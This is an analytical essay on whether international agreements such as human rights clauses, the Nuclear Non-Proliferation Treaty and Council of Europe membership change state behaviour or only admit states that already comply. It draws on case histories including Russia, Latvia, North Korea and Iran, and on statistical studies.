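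One study coded 249 agreements and matched country-years with and without human rights clauses, using data for 174 countries up to 2009. It found no detectable effect on repression from human rights clauses in general or from binding ones. In the same models, states that had ratified the covenant and the torture convention were more repressive, as in Hathaway's results. Fariss's criticism applies to this finding too.

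Spilker and Böhmelt matched on fairly few variables. For binding clauses they used trade, democracy and earlier ratifications, and for clauses in general only trade and democracy. They didn't match on how repressive the state had been before. Their finding that the effect vanishes is consistent with selection, but it doesn't show directly that the governments that accepted clauses were already disposed to comply.

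Their main illustration is a pair of European Union agreements that they date to 2003. The agreement with Chile, by then a settled democracy, included a binding human rights clause, and they say that the agreement with Egypt did not mention human rights. However, the wider association agreement that the EU and Egypt signed in 2001 does make respect for human rights an essential element. The EU has seldom been willing to suspend trade over such clauses, so Egypt may have accepted that one because it expected no penalty, and a penalty screens governments only if they expect it to be imposed.

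### Treaties compared across policy fields

Hoffman and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, compared these findings with those from other fields. They searched systematically for studies measuring a treaty's effects, found 224, and statistically combined the results of the 82 better ones. The studies covered trade, finance, human rights, the environment, security, humanitarian law and maritime affairs. Only the trade and finance treaties consistently had the effects their drafters intended. Of the design features that negotiators can choose, such as reporting duties, complaint procedures and enforcement, only enforcement showed any potential to make treaties in the other fields more effective.

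A review like this inherits the weaknesses of the studies it combines. Selection tends to make trade and finance treaties look more effective than they are and, at least among dictatorships, to hide the effects of human rights treaties, so some of the gap between the fields may come from which states join. The finding about enforcement has a similar problem, because states choose whether to accept enforceable obligations, and those that expect to comply have the least reason to refuse.

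## The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and states that had no weapons programme

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, has far stronger enforcement than any human rights treaty. It recognizes five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, these members get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the five to negotiate disarmament.

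About 186 states have joined on these terms, and only North Korea has left. No country has produced nuclear weapons while under the treaty and its inspections, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an article from CSIS, a research institute in Washington.

This record could be almost entirely the result of screening. Most of the 186 had no reactors, no weapons scientists and no enemy threatening enough to justify building a bomb, so they gave up nothing by promising not to build one. Inspections were a small burden because the IAEA suspends most of its checks on states with hardly any nuclear material. Richard Betts, an American political scientist, argued that if the treaty itself prevented proliferation, someone should be able to name a country that would have sought the bomb without it, and he said he could think of none. Two other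 skeptics, Etel Solingen and Jacques Hymans, explain restraint by causes inside each country. Solingen argues that governments whose supporters depend on foreign trade and investment have reason to avoid weapons. Hymans argues that very few leaders have the mixture of fear and national pride that makes them want a bomb.

### How many members had anything to give up?

Bleek's *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (2017) has the best published list, with 31 countries that at least explored the possibility of a nuclear weapons program. Of these, 17 launched one and ten acquired deliverable weapons. The 31 include the five recognized nuclear-weapon states, as well as India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty. Excluding these eight leaves at most 23 non-nuclear members that ever explored the option, about one in eight of all non-nuclear members, and at most nine that ever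 launched a program. Iraq, Iran and Syria seem to have begun only after joining, so perhaps twenty had explored weapons beforehand.

On these figures, nearly nine in ten non-nuclear members had never taken a first step toward a bomb when they made their promise. For them, the skeptics seem to be right that the treaty admitted states that already complied. The count is weaker evidence of what these states would have done later without the treaty. Canada and the Netherlands could have built weapons if they had wanted to, and in 1963 President Kennedy feared a world of 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. Some governments may have felt no need for a bomb because they expected their neighbors not to build one.

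The states that stayed out fit the screening account well. An essay on Bunk, a history website, lists Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa as countries with active weapons programs that declined to join, and describes the early treaty as "more signal than barrier". South Africa, Argentina and Brazil all joined in the 1990s, after giving up their programs.

### What the statistical studies found

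In *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Jo and Gartzke (2007) studied which states start nuclear weapons programmes and which acquire the weapons. They grouped the possible causes into opportunity, such as technology and wealth, and willingness, such as threats from rivals. In their *Codebook and Data Notes* (Jo and Gartzke 2006), they treat a weapons programme as a practically necessary stage before possessing a bomb. With the other causes held constant, NPT members were less likely to have a programme, but Jo and Gartzke found no sign that the treaty had reduced proliferation worldwide.

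A treaty that only screened states would produce both findings, since states with no interest in weapons would join and all states would behave as before. However, the worldwide test is weak because there is only one world to observe, and its treaty membership rose steadily over decades in which technology spread and the Cold War ended.

In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016) tried to account for the fact that states choose whether to join the NPT. They estimated each state's probability of ratifying the treaty in a given year from its willingness to join treaties and other characteristics, using the kind of willingness measure Lupu had built for his work on human rights. They then ran a regression on a matched sample of members and non-members.

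CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports that a state's estimated chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 percent outside the treaty and 1.14 percent inside it, or more than four-fifths lower. An omitted cause would need to have quite a large effect to reverse this result, which the article calls the most credible statistical answer so far. The article also reproduces Fuhrmann and Lupu's summary of 13 earlier or related tests, of which six linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

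These rates depend on very few countries. In a thousand country-years, they come to about 67 and 11 years of pursuit, and a single fifteen-year program contributes fifteen of those years. A researcher can change the result by dating the start of one program differently or by deciding that another never qualified as a program. Even the number of programs launched is uncertain, because one published summary of Bleek's paper gives 17 and another gives 16.

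Secrecy probably also makes the treaty look more effective than it is. A member that seeks a bomb is breaking a promise, so it has more reason to hide the work than a state that never made one. If researchers miss more programmes among members than among non-members, they will overestimate the gap between the two groups.

The preference measure has the same gap here as for human rights, since Iraq and Libya signed the treaty and still wanted a bomb. Pressure from a powerful ally is even harder to control for, because an ally that can make a state ratify can also make it abandon a weapons programme. The regression would then attribute the ally's influence to the treaty. For reasons like these, the CSIS article suggests that statistics may not be able to determine the treaty's effect, and recommends close study of individual countries as a partial substitute.

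### South Africa gives up its bombs, then joins

Wellerstein notes in *Proliferation, Nuclear* that South Africa developed a small arsenal in the 1980s and dismantled it in the 1990s. South Africa had six finished bombs when F. W. de Klerk became president in 1989. He ordered their destruction, and the country joined the treaty in July 1991, but he did not tell the public about the bombs until 1993.

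For two decades the treaty simply screened South Africa out, since the government wanted nuclear weapons and refused to promise not to have them. Its later decision to disarm is harder to classify. The war in Angola was ending, Cuban troops were leaving the region, and President de Klerk was preparing to end apartheid, so the bombs had lost most of their military purpose. But de Klerk also wanted foreign governments to accept South Africa again, and joining the treaty was one of the conditions. Destroying the weapons in order to qualify would count as anticipatory compliance. The treaty probably affected how and when South Africa disarmed, but there is much less evidence that it caused the decision.

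### South Korea and Taiwan join and keep working

South Korea's programme began after the United States withdrew an army division from the country in 1971. President Park Chung-hee's government negotiated to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel. South Korea ratified the NPT in April 1975, under pressure from the United States and from Canada, which was selling it a reactor. But it dropped the French contract only in early 1976, after American officials warned that the whole relationship, including military protection, was at risk.

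Taiwan ratified the treaty in 1970 but continued research that could have led to a bomb. The United States made it stop work on plutonium in the late 1970s. In 1988, after a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist defected with evidence of renewed work, the United States made it shut down its research reactor.

The treaty did not screen out either government, and ratification alone did not stop their programs. Both changed course against their own inclination, mainly under pressure from the United States, on whose protection they depended. The treaty helped a little. It gave inspectors a right to visit the sites, and it let the United States ask its allies to keep a promise they had already made to other states, which is easier than demanding a private favor. We cannot tell from these two cases whether American pressure would have worked as well without the treaty.

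### Iraq, Libya and North Korea break the promise

Iraq ratified the treaty in 1969. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq built up a large secret effort to enrich uranium, while IAEA inspectors kept visiting the facilities it had declared. Inspectors learned the scale of the work only after Iraq lost the Gulf War of 1991, and the IAEA then sought wider powers to look for undeclared sites. The treaty neither screened Iraq out nor stopped the enrichment effort, but it did oblige the government to work in secret, which was probably slower and more expensive.

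Libya signed the treaty in 1968 under King Idris and ratified it in 1975 under Muammar Gaddafi, who had overthrown Idris and was already interested in nuclear weapons. Gaddafi's government later bought centrifuge equipment for enriching uranium from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Libya gave up its weapons program in December 2003, after secret talks with the United States and Britain and the interception of a ship carrying centrifuge parts. It did so mainly because of the work of foreign intelligence services and the hope of ending its isolation.

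North Korea joined the treaty in 1985, when the Soviet Union made membership a condition of supplying power reactors. It therefore had a reason to join that was unrelated to giving up weapons, as in the ten-state model when the benefit of membership is large and the organization accepts a promise. It delayed inspections until 1992. The inspectors then found that its account of its plutonium did not match the evidence, and North Korea announced that it would withdraw. It suspended that decision, froze its reactor under a 1994 deal with the United States, left the treaty in 2003, and tested a bomb in 2006.

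The treaty failed to screen out North Korea and ultimately failed to constrain it. It did expose North Korea's plutonium, which led to nine years of bargaining and a freeze that lasted for most of that time. This was a smaller effect than compliance would have been, but India's neighbors had no comparable benefit before India's 1974 test.

These histories are not a representative sample. Governments that broke the treaty left evidence such as reactors, purchase records and defectors, but a cabinet that discussed a bomb and dropped the idea, partly because it would have meant breaking a treaty, may have left only a few lines in a closed archive. Betts may have been unable to name such a country because there was none, or because historians rarely see such decisions.

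### Enforcement by the great powers

The Korean and Taiwanese cases suggest that the treaty works when a strong state enforces it. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman 2015) offers a theory of this enforcement that combines two usually competing accounts. In one, the treaty is a grand bargain that most states accept freely because they prefer a world with few nuclear powers. In the other, it is a cartel in which the existing nuclear powers force everyone else to go without the weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that neither account is sufficient alone, because the superpowers have to coerce some states and can manage this only if most states comply voluntarily.

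In a hypothetical example, ten states can build a bomb. Two want one whatever happens, and eight want one only if others get it. Coercing one state costs 5, and each superpower would spend up to 6 to keep all ten from having nuclear weapons.

- If all ten had to be coerced, the cost would be 50, and nobody would pay it.
- If the eight comply voluntarily, only two have to be coerced, for a total of 10. One superpower alone would still refuse, but two that split the bill pay 5 each and go ahead.
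- If the superpowers do not act, the two determined states build bombs and the other eight follow.

Neither superpower wants to discipline its own allies while the other lets its allies arm, which gives them a further reason to act together. Coe and Vaynman attribute the superpowers' willingness to cooperate to the trouble each had with a newly nuclear ally, France for the United States and China for the Soviet Union. They document cooperation in negotiating and enforcing the treaty, and their data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply support their predictions. They conclude that the regime has substantially reduced proliferation.

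On this theory, the count of uninterested members is misleading evidence of screening. All eight states in the example would have built bombs if the superpowers had not stopped the other two, even though the eight promise willingly, never start a program and never need a warning. Comparing members with non-members cannot detect this effect, because stopping the two determined states reassures both groups. Easy promises also help the superpowers direct their pressure, because when nearly every state has joined, the few holdouts are conspicuous.

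In Maddux and Macdonald (2017), *Article Review Forum 68*, a collection of reviews, the historian Leopoldo Nuti doubts Coe and Vaynman's claim that quarrels with France and China led the superpowers to cooperate against proliferation. He thinks Soviet leaders worried mainly about a nuclear-armed West Germany, and that the two superpowers had to stabilize their rivalry once each could destroy the other. On his reading, their cooperation was a by-product of the Cold War balance. If he is right, Coe and Vaynman's theory of enforcement could still hold, but enforcement itself would depend on conditions that may not return.

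Enforcement was also uneven. When the United States needed Pakistan's help after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Defense Secretary Harold Brown said of the objection to Pakistan's nuclear program that "we will now set that aside for the time being", a remark the historian Hal Brands quotes in the same forum. Julia Macdonald, another reviewer, suspects that Washington would have gone further against Israel, South Africa and Pakistan if those countries had been less important to it. She also asks what happens to the regime if one superpower has to bear the burden alone, and whether China would share the Soviet interest in cooperating.

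Bell (2023) argues that the sources of American influence over would-be nuclear states are declining, so the United States will find it harder to make and keep non-proliferation deals and will have to "pay more" for them. In January 2026 the Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warned of a three-way arms race between the United States, China and Russia, and argued that their competition is eroding the cooperation that non-proliferation has depended on. If Coe and Vaynman are right, the treaty could lose much of its effect while keeping all its members for years. Weaker enforcement would show first among the few states determined to get weapons, and only later among those that had never needed monitoring.

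### What the promise of an uninterested state is worth

Suppose a state does not want a nuclear weapon, and its neighbor will build one only if it suspects the state of doing so. The state's promise not to build one does not change its own plans, but inspectors' reports that it is keeping the promise may change the neighbor's. A promise that is easy for one state to keep can therefore benefit another.

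However, a promise that almost every state makes is not very informative by itself. Kaplow (2015) argues that institutions that only screen states can still matter, because membership in several of them together gives information about what a state wants. Suppose that nine in ten states are sincere, and that every sincere state and nine in ten insincere ones join the basic treaty. Learning that a state has joined raises the chance that it is sincere only from 90 to 91 percent. Now suppose there are four further arrangements, such as stricter inspections or a ban on nuclear tests, and each attracts eight in ten sincere states and four in ten insincere ones. If the decisions are independent, a state that has joined all four as well is more than 99 percent likely to be sincere. These figures are invented, and real decisions are not independent, since a government that wants to look harmless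 can sign everything. But a neighbor still learns more from a state's record of optional commitments than from its membership in the basic treaty.

The promise also gives other states legal grounds to act if it is broken. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, so they did not breach it by building weapons. North Korea had joined, so when inspectors doubted its figures, the IAEA could demand access to more sites and report its refusal to the UN Security Council. Governments that want to impose sanctions can then present them as a response to a breach, which makes it easier for other countries to join in.

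Finally, a state's interests can change, and a promise that was easy to keep in 1970 may become hard to keep when a war starts, an ally leaves or a revolution brings in new rulers. The CSIS article on statistics describes a state whose leaders ratify the treaty and whose later leaders want weapons and regret the ratification. They can withdraw on three months' notice, but leaving would expel the inspectors and reveal their plans to countries that might use sanctions or force. If each of 180 uninterested states had a 5 percent chance of acquiring such leaders at some point in fifty years, about nine would acquire them. No one could identify those nine in advance, so founders who want to bind them have to collect promises from all 180 states, even though most of the promises will never matter.

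Iran is the most important example. The Shah's government ratified the treaty in 1970, and the Islamic Republic inherited the commitment after the 1979 revolution. Its secret enrichment work came to light in 2002, and the UN later imposed sanctions. A 2015 deal limited its enrichment, but the United States abandoned the deal in 2018, and Iran then enriched uranium to 60 percent, close to weapons grade. Over more than four decades, the Islamic Republic neither tested a bomb nor left the treaty, though fear of attack could explain its caution as well as the treaty could.

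In June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites nine days later. Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, and UN sanctions returned in September. Iran was still a member of the treaty at the end of the year.

Iran's membership gave other governments years of inspection reports and a legal basis for sanctions, which is much of what a treaty commitment can provide once a state's interests have changed. The strikes on Iran may have changed how other governments in the same position view membership. North Korea left the treaty, built a bomb and has not been attacked, whereas Iran was attacked while still a member. A government that now regrets its predecessor's decision to join could reasonably conclude that withdrawal is dangerous, but it could also conclude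 that membership offers little protection once a stronger state has decided to attack.

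## The Council of Europe: admitting states first and reforming them afterwards

The NPT relies on inspectors, backed by powerful states, to hold reluctant governments to their promise. In the 1990s the Council of Europe admitted governments that did not yet meet its entry standard, hoping that membership itself would change how they treated their citizens.

The Council was founded in 1949 to protect democracy, human rights and the rule of law, and is separate from the European Union. Its members' foreign ministers, sitting as the Committee of Ministers, may invite any European state that they consider "able and willing" to respect those principles. They first ask the opinion of the Parliamentary Assembly, whose members come from national parliaments. The Council therefore has an entry test, unlike the human rights treaties that any government may ratify, but politicians decide who has passed.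 New members also promise to ratify the European Convention on Human Rights, which lets people bring cases against their own government before a court in Strasbourg.

Peter Leuprecht, the Council's deputy secretary-general, called the new policy "therapeutic admission" and warned that therapy works only if the patient consents. He resigned in protest when the Council decided to admit Russia and Croatia.

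### Why members admitted Russia

Russia applied to join the Council in May 1992. The next month the Committee of Ministers told the Assembly that its members agreed Russia should join as soon as it met the conditions. The Assembly then consulted judges and commissioners from the Strasbourg human rights bodies. Four of them spent twelve days in Russia in 1994, interviewing officials and inspecting jails. They concluded that Russia did not meet the Council's standards for democracy, human rights or the rule of law. The new constitution contained a long list of rights, but nearly everyone they met conceded that officials often ignored them.

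In December 1994 Russia attacked the breakaway republic of Chechnya, and the Assembly suspended Russia's application. The Assembly resumed work on it in September 1995, after a peace agreement that it described as fragile. Its legal committee still held that Russia was not a state based on the rule of law. Its political committee accepted that Russia did not meet the Council's standards but recommended admission, arguing that "integration is better than isolation". David Atkinson, a British member of parliament and one of three rapporteurs who advised the Assembly, told the British Parliament that Russia had not reached the Council's standards but was more likely to reach them as a member than "out in the cold" (Hansard, 1996).

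Other motives for admitting Russia had little to do with reforming it. Communists and nationalists had done well in the parliamentary elections of December 1995, and members did not want to humiliate President Boris Yeltsin before the presidential election in June. The Council also feared losing its importance to the European Union, and rumors of a separate human rights system for the former Soviet states added to that worry. The Council had already admitted Romania in 1993 despite a report that Romania failed several requirements, because some members argued that refusing entry would leave them no means of pressure.

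On January 25, 1996, the Assembly voted 164 to 35 for Russia's admission, which required a two-thirds majority. Russia became the 39th member on February 28, as the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Joins Council of Europe* (1996) reported.

*Accession Rules for International Institutions* (Schneider and Urpelainen 2012) offers a reason to think the Council gave away leverage early. In its formal model, when every member must agree to an admission, the applicant does not know how much reform will be enough, and this uncertainty can benefit powerful members. An applicant that badly wants to join may do more than the minimum to be safe. Russia had less reason to do so, since the Committee had announced its goodwill in 1992 and everyone could see how much members feared Yeltsin's defeat.

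### What Russia promised and what it did

*Russia's request for membership of the Council of Europe* (Parliamentary Assembly, 1996) lists twenty-five undertakings. Russia was to ratify the European Convention on Human Rights within a year, stop executions from the day it joined, and ratify Protocol No. 6 to the Convention, which abolishes the death penalty in peacetime, within three years. It was also to withdraw its army from Moldova, reject any threat of force against its neighbors, and take pre-trial prisons away from the security service.

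Some members thought the Assembly was asking too much. Baroness Chalker, a British minister, told the House of Lords that accepting the recommendation did not mean endorsing every point in it, and ten days later she expressed concern about the Assembly's "growing list of conditions". Human Rights Watch's *Russia's Human Rights Obligations as a Member of the Council of Europe* noted that Russia was about to miss its first ratification deadline, in February 1997, and that the Council was not known to have issued a warning or prepared a sanction. Russia ratified the Convention in May 1998, more than a year late.

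Russia did carry out much of the legal program. Parliament passed a new criminal code in 1996, created a human rights commissioner in 1997, and in 2001 passed a code of criminal procedure that moved decisions on pre-trial detention from prosecutors to judges. Experts from the Council and the US Department of Justice helped with much of this work. Yeltsin had promised many of these laws in a letter to the Assembly in January 1995, a year before entry. Russian reformers wanted to replace the Soviet codes regardless of membership, so Yeltsin may have been describing existing plans, or the wish to join may have given those plans higher priority.

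Russia was worse at keeping the promises that would have reduced the state's power. It kept troops in Moldova, went to war with Georgia in 2008 and annexed Crimea in 2014.

The death penalty fits that pattern badly. Most Russians favored executions, and shortly after entry Yeltsin admitted that the moratorium would not come soon, as the Jamestown Foundation reported. In May 1996 he issued a decree on phasing out executions, and its title linked the decree to Russia's entry into the Council. Executions continued until late that summer. Russia signed Protocol No. 6 in 1997, but its parliament never ratified it. In 1999 the Constitutional Court barred death sentences until every region had jury trials. In 2009, when the last region was about to introduce them, the court extended the ban, partly because Russia had signed the protocol.

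The moratorium on executions is the best evidence that membership constrained Russia. The policy was unpopular, Yeltsin's decree named the Council, and the judges relied on Russia's signature. The moratorium also survived Russia's departure from the Council and politicians' calls for executions after the attack on a Moscow concert hall in March 2024. A rival explanation is that Vladimir Putin, Yeltsin's successor, had spoken against capital punishment and saw little to gain from restoring it.

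### Judgments from Strasbourg

Anatoly Burdov, a pensioner who had worked on the Chernobyl cleanup, brought the first Russian case that the Strasbourg court decided. Russian courts had awarded him compensation, but the state had not paid it. The Strasbourg court ruled in his favor in 2002 and again in 2009, over the same failure. In 2010 Russia passed a law that let people claim compensation when the authorities were slow to carry out a judgment.

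That sequence was fairly typical. Russia generally paid the sums the court awarded to individuals but was slow to change the practices behind the cases. The court found violations of the right to liberty every year from 2003 to 2022, and of the right to a fair trial in nearly all of those years. Russia's share of the court's judgments on the merits rose from single digits to 32 percent in 2022. The rise partly reflects more Russians learning to use the court, so it does not measure how much worse the state behaved.

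Russia later defied the European Court of Human Rights openly. In 2014 the court awarded about €1.8 billion, its largest award ever, to shareholders of Yukos, an oil company that Russia had broken up. A 2015 law empowered the Russian Constitutional Court to block judgments that it found contrary to the constitution, and the Constitutional Court used this power to rule that the constitution barred Russia from paying.

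Membership also gave Russia leverage over the Council. From 2006 to 2010 Russia was the only member that refused to ratify a reform of the court's procedures, at a time when roughly a quarter of the pending cases came from Russia. After the annexation of Crimea, the Assembly took away the Russian delegation's voting rights. The delegation stopped attending, and in 2017 Russia stopped paying its contributions. The Assembly let the delegation back in in 2019. Supporters of the decision argued that Russian citizens would otherwise lose access to the court.

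The Committee of Ministers ended Russia's membership on March 16, 2022, according to the Venice Commission's *Russian Federation*, a chronology kept by the Council's advisers on constitutional law. Russia had launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine twenty days earlier. Russia ceased to be a party to the Convention that September, when about 17,000 applications against it were still pending.

### Latvia changed its law before it joined

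The Council was stricter with Latvia. *International Actors on the Domestic Scene* (Kelley 2004) describes how the Council used the offer of admission to change Latvia's citizenship law. When Latvia regained independence in 1991, it restored citizenship only to people who had been citizens before 1940 and to their descendants. This left about 700,000 residents, mostly Russian speakers, without citizenship. In 1994 its parliament was working on a law that would have capped naturalizations at about 2,000 a year, so tens of thousands of people would have died before their turn.

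The Council told a Latvian delegation that the citizenship quotas would keep the country out. Parliament passed them anyway in June. Prime Minister Valdis Birkavs asked the president to send the law back, saying it must not "bar our way to Europe". In July parliament replaced the quotas with a timetable under which groups of residents could apply for citizenship in turn. Latvia joined in February 1995.

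This is an unusually well-documented case of anticipatory compliance. The same parliament reversed its vote within weeks, with no election in between, and ministers publicly gave the reason. Simmons and Hopkins hoped country specialists would find this kind of evidence for the IMF's Article VIII.

The Council's influence dropped once it had admitted Latvia. Latvia's new law still denied automatic citizenship to stateless children, and several years of advice did not change this. Latvia amended the law in 1998, when the European Union, which it had not yet joined, tied the issue to admission.

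In Romania's case, the Council accepted a promise instead. In 1993 the Assembly called on Romania to pass a law on national minorities, in keeping with its government's commitments. The party of the Hungarian minority produced a draft that December, but little happened. Two rapporteurs complained in March 1994, and the government promised again. In January 1995 it formed a coalition with three nationalist parties, which ended the draft's chances of passing. Several of its provisions entered other laws after President Ion Iliescu left office, but the promised law never passed.

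The Council did sometimes secure reforms after entry. Ukraine joined in November 1995 and promised to stop executions at once, but it continued them until 1997. The Assembly threatened action against the Ukrainian delegation, and in December 1999 Ukraine's Constitutional Court struck down the death penalty. An organization that can expel members keeps some leverage over them, provided they believe it will do so.

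### Membership conditions and persuasion compared

Kelley's study covers Latvia and Romania, along with Estonia and Slovakia. She followed their laws on ethnic minorities from 1991 to 1999 and interviewed 76 participants and experts. She divided the history into 64 cases, each covering one issue under one government, and asked whether the resulting law matched international standards. Three organizations were active: the Council, the European Union (EU) and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). The OSCE could only persuade, because all four countries already belonged to it. The Council and the EU could also make admission depend on a law. The counts come from the tables in *International Actors on the Domestic Scene*.

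| What the organizations did | Law met standards | Partly met them | Did not | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 2 | 16 | 20 |
| Persuasion or social pressure only | 2 | 5 | 18 | 25 |
| Membership conditions as well | 14 | 2 | 3 | 19 |

With a membership condition, 74 percent of the laws fully met the standards. With persuasion alone, 8 percent did, no better than the 10 percent when no organization was involved. Where domestic opposition was strong, persuasion alone produced a law that fully met the standards in none of 15 attempts, while conditions did so in 7 of 12. In Kelley's regression, the estimated chance of full success against strong opposition is 3 percent with persuasion and 57 percent when organizations added conditions.

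The organizations chose where to attach conditions, so the rows may differ in other ways. Kelley replies that the organizations intervened more often when opposition was strong, which should have made them look less effective. The 64 cases are also less independent than they appear, because one parliament might decide several of them and the same government might want EU membership throughout. Kelley also measured laws, not how officials applied them.

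The organizations never used conditions without persuasion, so she could not observe conditions alone and looked at timing instead. Slovakia's parliament twice passed a penal code amendment aimed at opponents of the government, and the president sent it back each time. In February 1997, on the third attempt, a few members of the governing coalition defected and the amendment failed. Hardly anybody had lobbied them since the previous vote, but an EU report on Slovakia's suitability for membership was due that summer. She concludes that conditions motivated governments, while persuasion helped them work out what to put in the law.

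None of the policy changes she studied had been reversed when she wrote, but all four countries still hoped to enter the EU. Latvia joined in 2004, which removed that incentive. It later eased its citizenship rules further and, from 2020, granted citizenship automatically to the newborn children of non-citizens. But it became more restrictive on schooling and phased out teaching in Russian.

Kelley found that a government's willingness to compromise depended less on its starting position than on how much it wanted the reward. A condition would therefore have little effect on a government indifferent to membership. Her sample includes no such government, because all four governments she studied wanted to join an international organization.

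### How belonging might change a government

The Council of Europe admitted Russia in the hope that taking part would change it, a process called socialization. In a 2001 article and then in his book *Social States* (2008), Alastair Iain Johnston, a political scientist who studies China, distinguished three ways this might happen.

- **Mimicking.** Officials who are new to an institution copy the language and procedures of the others, because that is the safest way to behave until they understand the place. Evidence for it would be copying that comes early, before anyone has weighed the costs and benefits.
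- **Social influence.** A government goes along because it wants status and dislikes being shamed, though its opinion of the rule has not changed. Its cooperation should grow with the size of the audience and stop at the least that will satisfy it, and officials should talk among themselves about the country's image.
- **Persuasion.** Officials come to believe that the rule is right or useful. They should then defend it at home when no foreigner is listening, and keep to it after the pressure has gone.

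For all three, a researcher must also show that nobody was paying or threatening the government, since either would explain the change more simply.

Johnston tested the ideas on China between 1980 and 2000, when it went from near-isolation to taking part in many security bodies, few of which had demanding entry conditions. After China joined the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva in 1980, it had to supply speeches, working papers and experts like other members, so it trained and recruited arms control specialists. Johnston treats much of this as mimicking.

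Johnston's main example of social influence is the treaty banning nuclear tests. China had carried out about 45 tests and the United States more than a thousand, so a ban would lock in China's disadvantage in weapons design. Johnston found no side payment or threat big enough to explain why China signed in 1996. Chinese officials worried about being seen to block a treaty that most of the world wanted, and the UN General Assembly adopted the text by 158 votes to 3. China signed but did not ratify, roughly as one would expect from a government that cares mainly about how other countries see it.

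His case for studying persuasion was the ASEAN Regional Forum, a body for discussing security in Asia that began in 1994. Chinese officials at first suspected that the United States would use the Forum against them. By the late 1990s, the officials who dealt with it were describing multilateral security talks as good for China, both to foreigners and in writing meant for Chinese readers.

The evidence for persuasion is the weakest of the three. It concerns a fairly small group in the foreign ministry, and the ministry may have chosen people who already liked the idea, in which case the screening took place inside the Chinese government. Officials who come to believe in a forum may also have little influence when the armed forces or the party leadership disagree. The test ban is harder to dismiss, though a government can value its reputation because it helps in later bargaining. Johnston distinguishes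 this motive from a wish for status itself, but the distinction is difficult to apply to a closed political system.

### Mixed results in Europe

In a 2005 special issue of the journal *International Organization*, edited by Jeffrey Checkel, contributors looked for socialization in European institutions, where it ought to be easiest to find. They distinguished officials who learn to play a role from those who adopt an organization's values as their own, and some found evidence of one or the other. Jeffrey Lewis described national diplomats in Brussels who had got into the habit of solving problems together, and Alexandra Gheciu found that NATO had taught its norms to Czech and Romanian elites.

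Other studies found that European institutions did little to change officials' views. Liesbet Hooghe surveyed senior officials of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and concluded that their support for European norms came mostly from earlier experience in their own countries. Jan Beyers found that long exposure to EU meetings did not reliably give national officials a European outlook. The institutions had recruited people who were already sympathetic, or whose views depended on what happened at home.

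Schimmelfennig's article in the issue, *Strategic Calculation and International Socialization* (2005), dealt with whole states. He argued that the prospect of joining the EU or NATO was necessary but not sufficient for lasting compliance in the Central and Eastern European countries that had been violating liberal norms. The prospect worked where liberal parties were strong enough to take power at some point, and failed where all the main parties stood to lose office by complying. That helps explain the case of Russia, where Putin's circle faced no liberal rival with a serious chance of replacing it.

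David Bearce and Stacy Bondanella (2007) ran a broader test in *Intergovernmental Organizations, Socialization, and Member-State Interest Convergence*. They counted the organizations that each pair of states had in common and used votes in the UN General Assembly to measure how similar the two states' interests were. Pairs with more shared memberships came to have more similar interests over the long run, and the effect was stronger for organizations with more developed structures.

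States also join organizations because their interests are converging, which makes the effect of membership hard to isolate. When communism fell in Hungary, its government began to vote more like Western governments at the UN, and over the next fifteen years it joined the Council of Europe, NATO and the EU. The revolution would have produced a correlation between shared memberships and similar votes even if attending meetings had changed no Hungarian official's mind. Comparing memberships with later votes does not solve this problem, because a government may join because it already intends to move closer to the other members. Davis and Wilf found that states that already voted with the United States applied sooner to the trade organizations.

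### Keeping risky states out

Many organizations, unlike the Council, screen states before admitting them. Kydd described NATO's criteria as a way to identify trustworthy candidates. *Screening out Risk* (Donno, Metzger and Russett 2015) paired states with intergovernmental organizations from 1951 to 2000 and found that states posing greater security risks were less likely to be members. Organizations with a security mandate and those with highly developed structures were the most selective.

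Earlier research sometimes credited those same organizations with doing the most for peace, but some of that apparent effect may be due to their admission policy. The same caution applies to Bearce and Bondanella's result, which was also strongest for the more structured organizations.

*Not letting ‘bad apples’ spoil the bunch* (Kaoutzanis, Poast and Urpelainen, 2016) examines the voting rules for admission in 324 organizations. Democratizing states often cannot yet join the valuable organizations of established democracies, so they found their own. The paper shows that they tend to give these organizations strict accession rules, which let the founders control who enters. It studies the rules founders write into charters and does not test whether those rules reform applicants.

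A strict entry test is also applied only once. *The Third Wave of Autocratization and International Organization Membership* (Debre and Sommerer, 2023) reports that some organizations in Europe and Latin America are no longer made up entirely of democracies, because members became less democratic after joining. The Council would have faced some of this problem even if it had made Russia wait ten years.

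### What a closed door costs

If the Council had kept Russia out in 1996, it would have avoided a blocked reform, a huge share of its court's caseload and several years of unpaid dues. It would also have kept its standard credible for later applicants, who could otherwise cite Russia's admission as a precedent, as Russia could cite Romania's. Finally, it would have kept its strongest means of influence over Russia, since Leuprecht and Kelley's cases both support the view that an organization has the most leverage before it admits a state.

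That leverage works only if the applicant keeps trying to join. Latvia was a small country that saw no future outside Europe, and a delay of a few months frightened its government. Members who wanted to admit Russia feared that a refusal would instead help Yeltsin's enemies and end the reforms. Nobody can test that fear, because the election took place after Russia had been admitted. Members did have partial alternatives, since Russia could receive contact and advice without full membership. It had sent special guests to the Assembly since 1992 and taken part in the Council's legal assistance programs. But ordinary Russians could gain access to the Strasbourg court only through full membership, and they had that access for 24 years.

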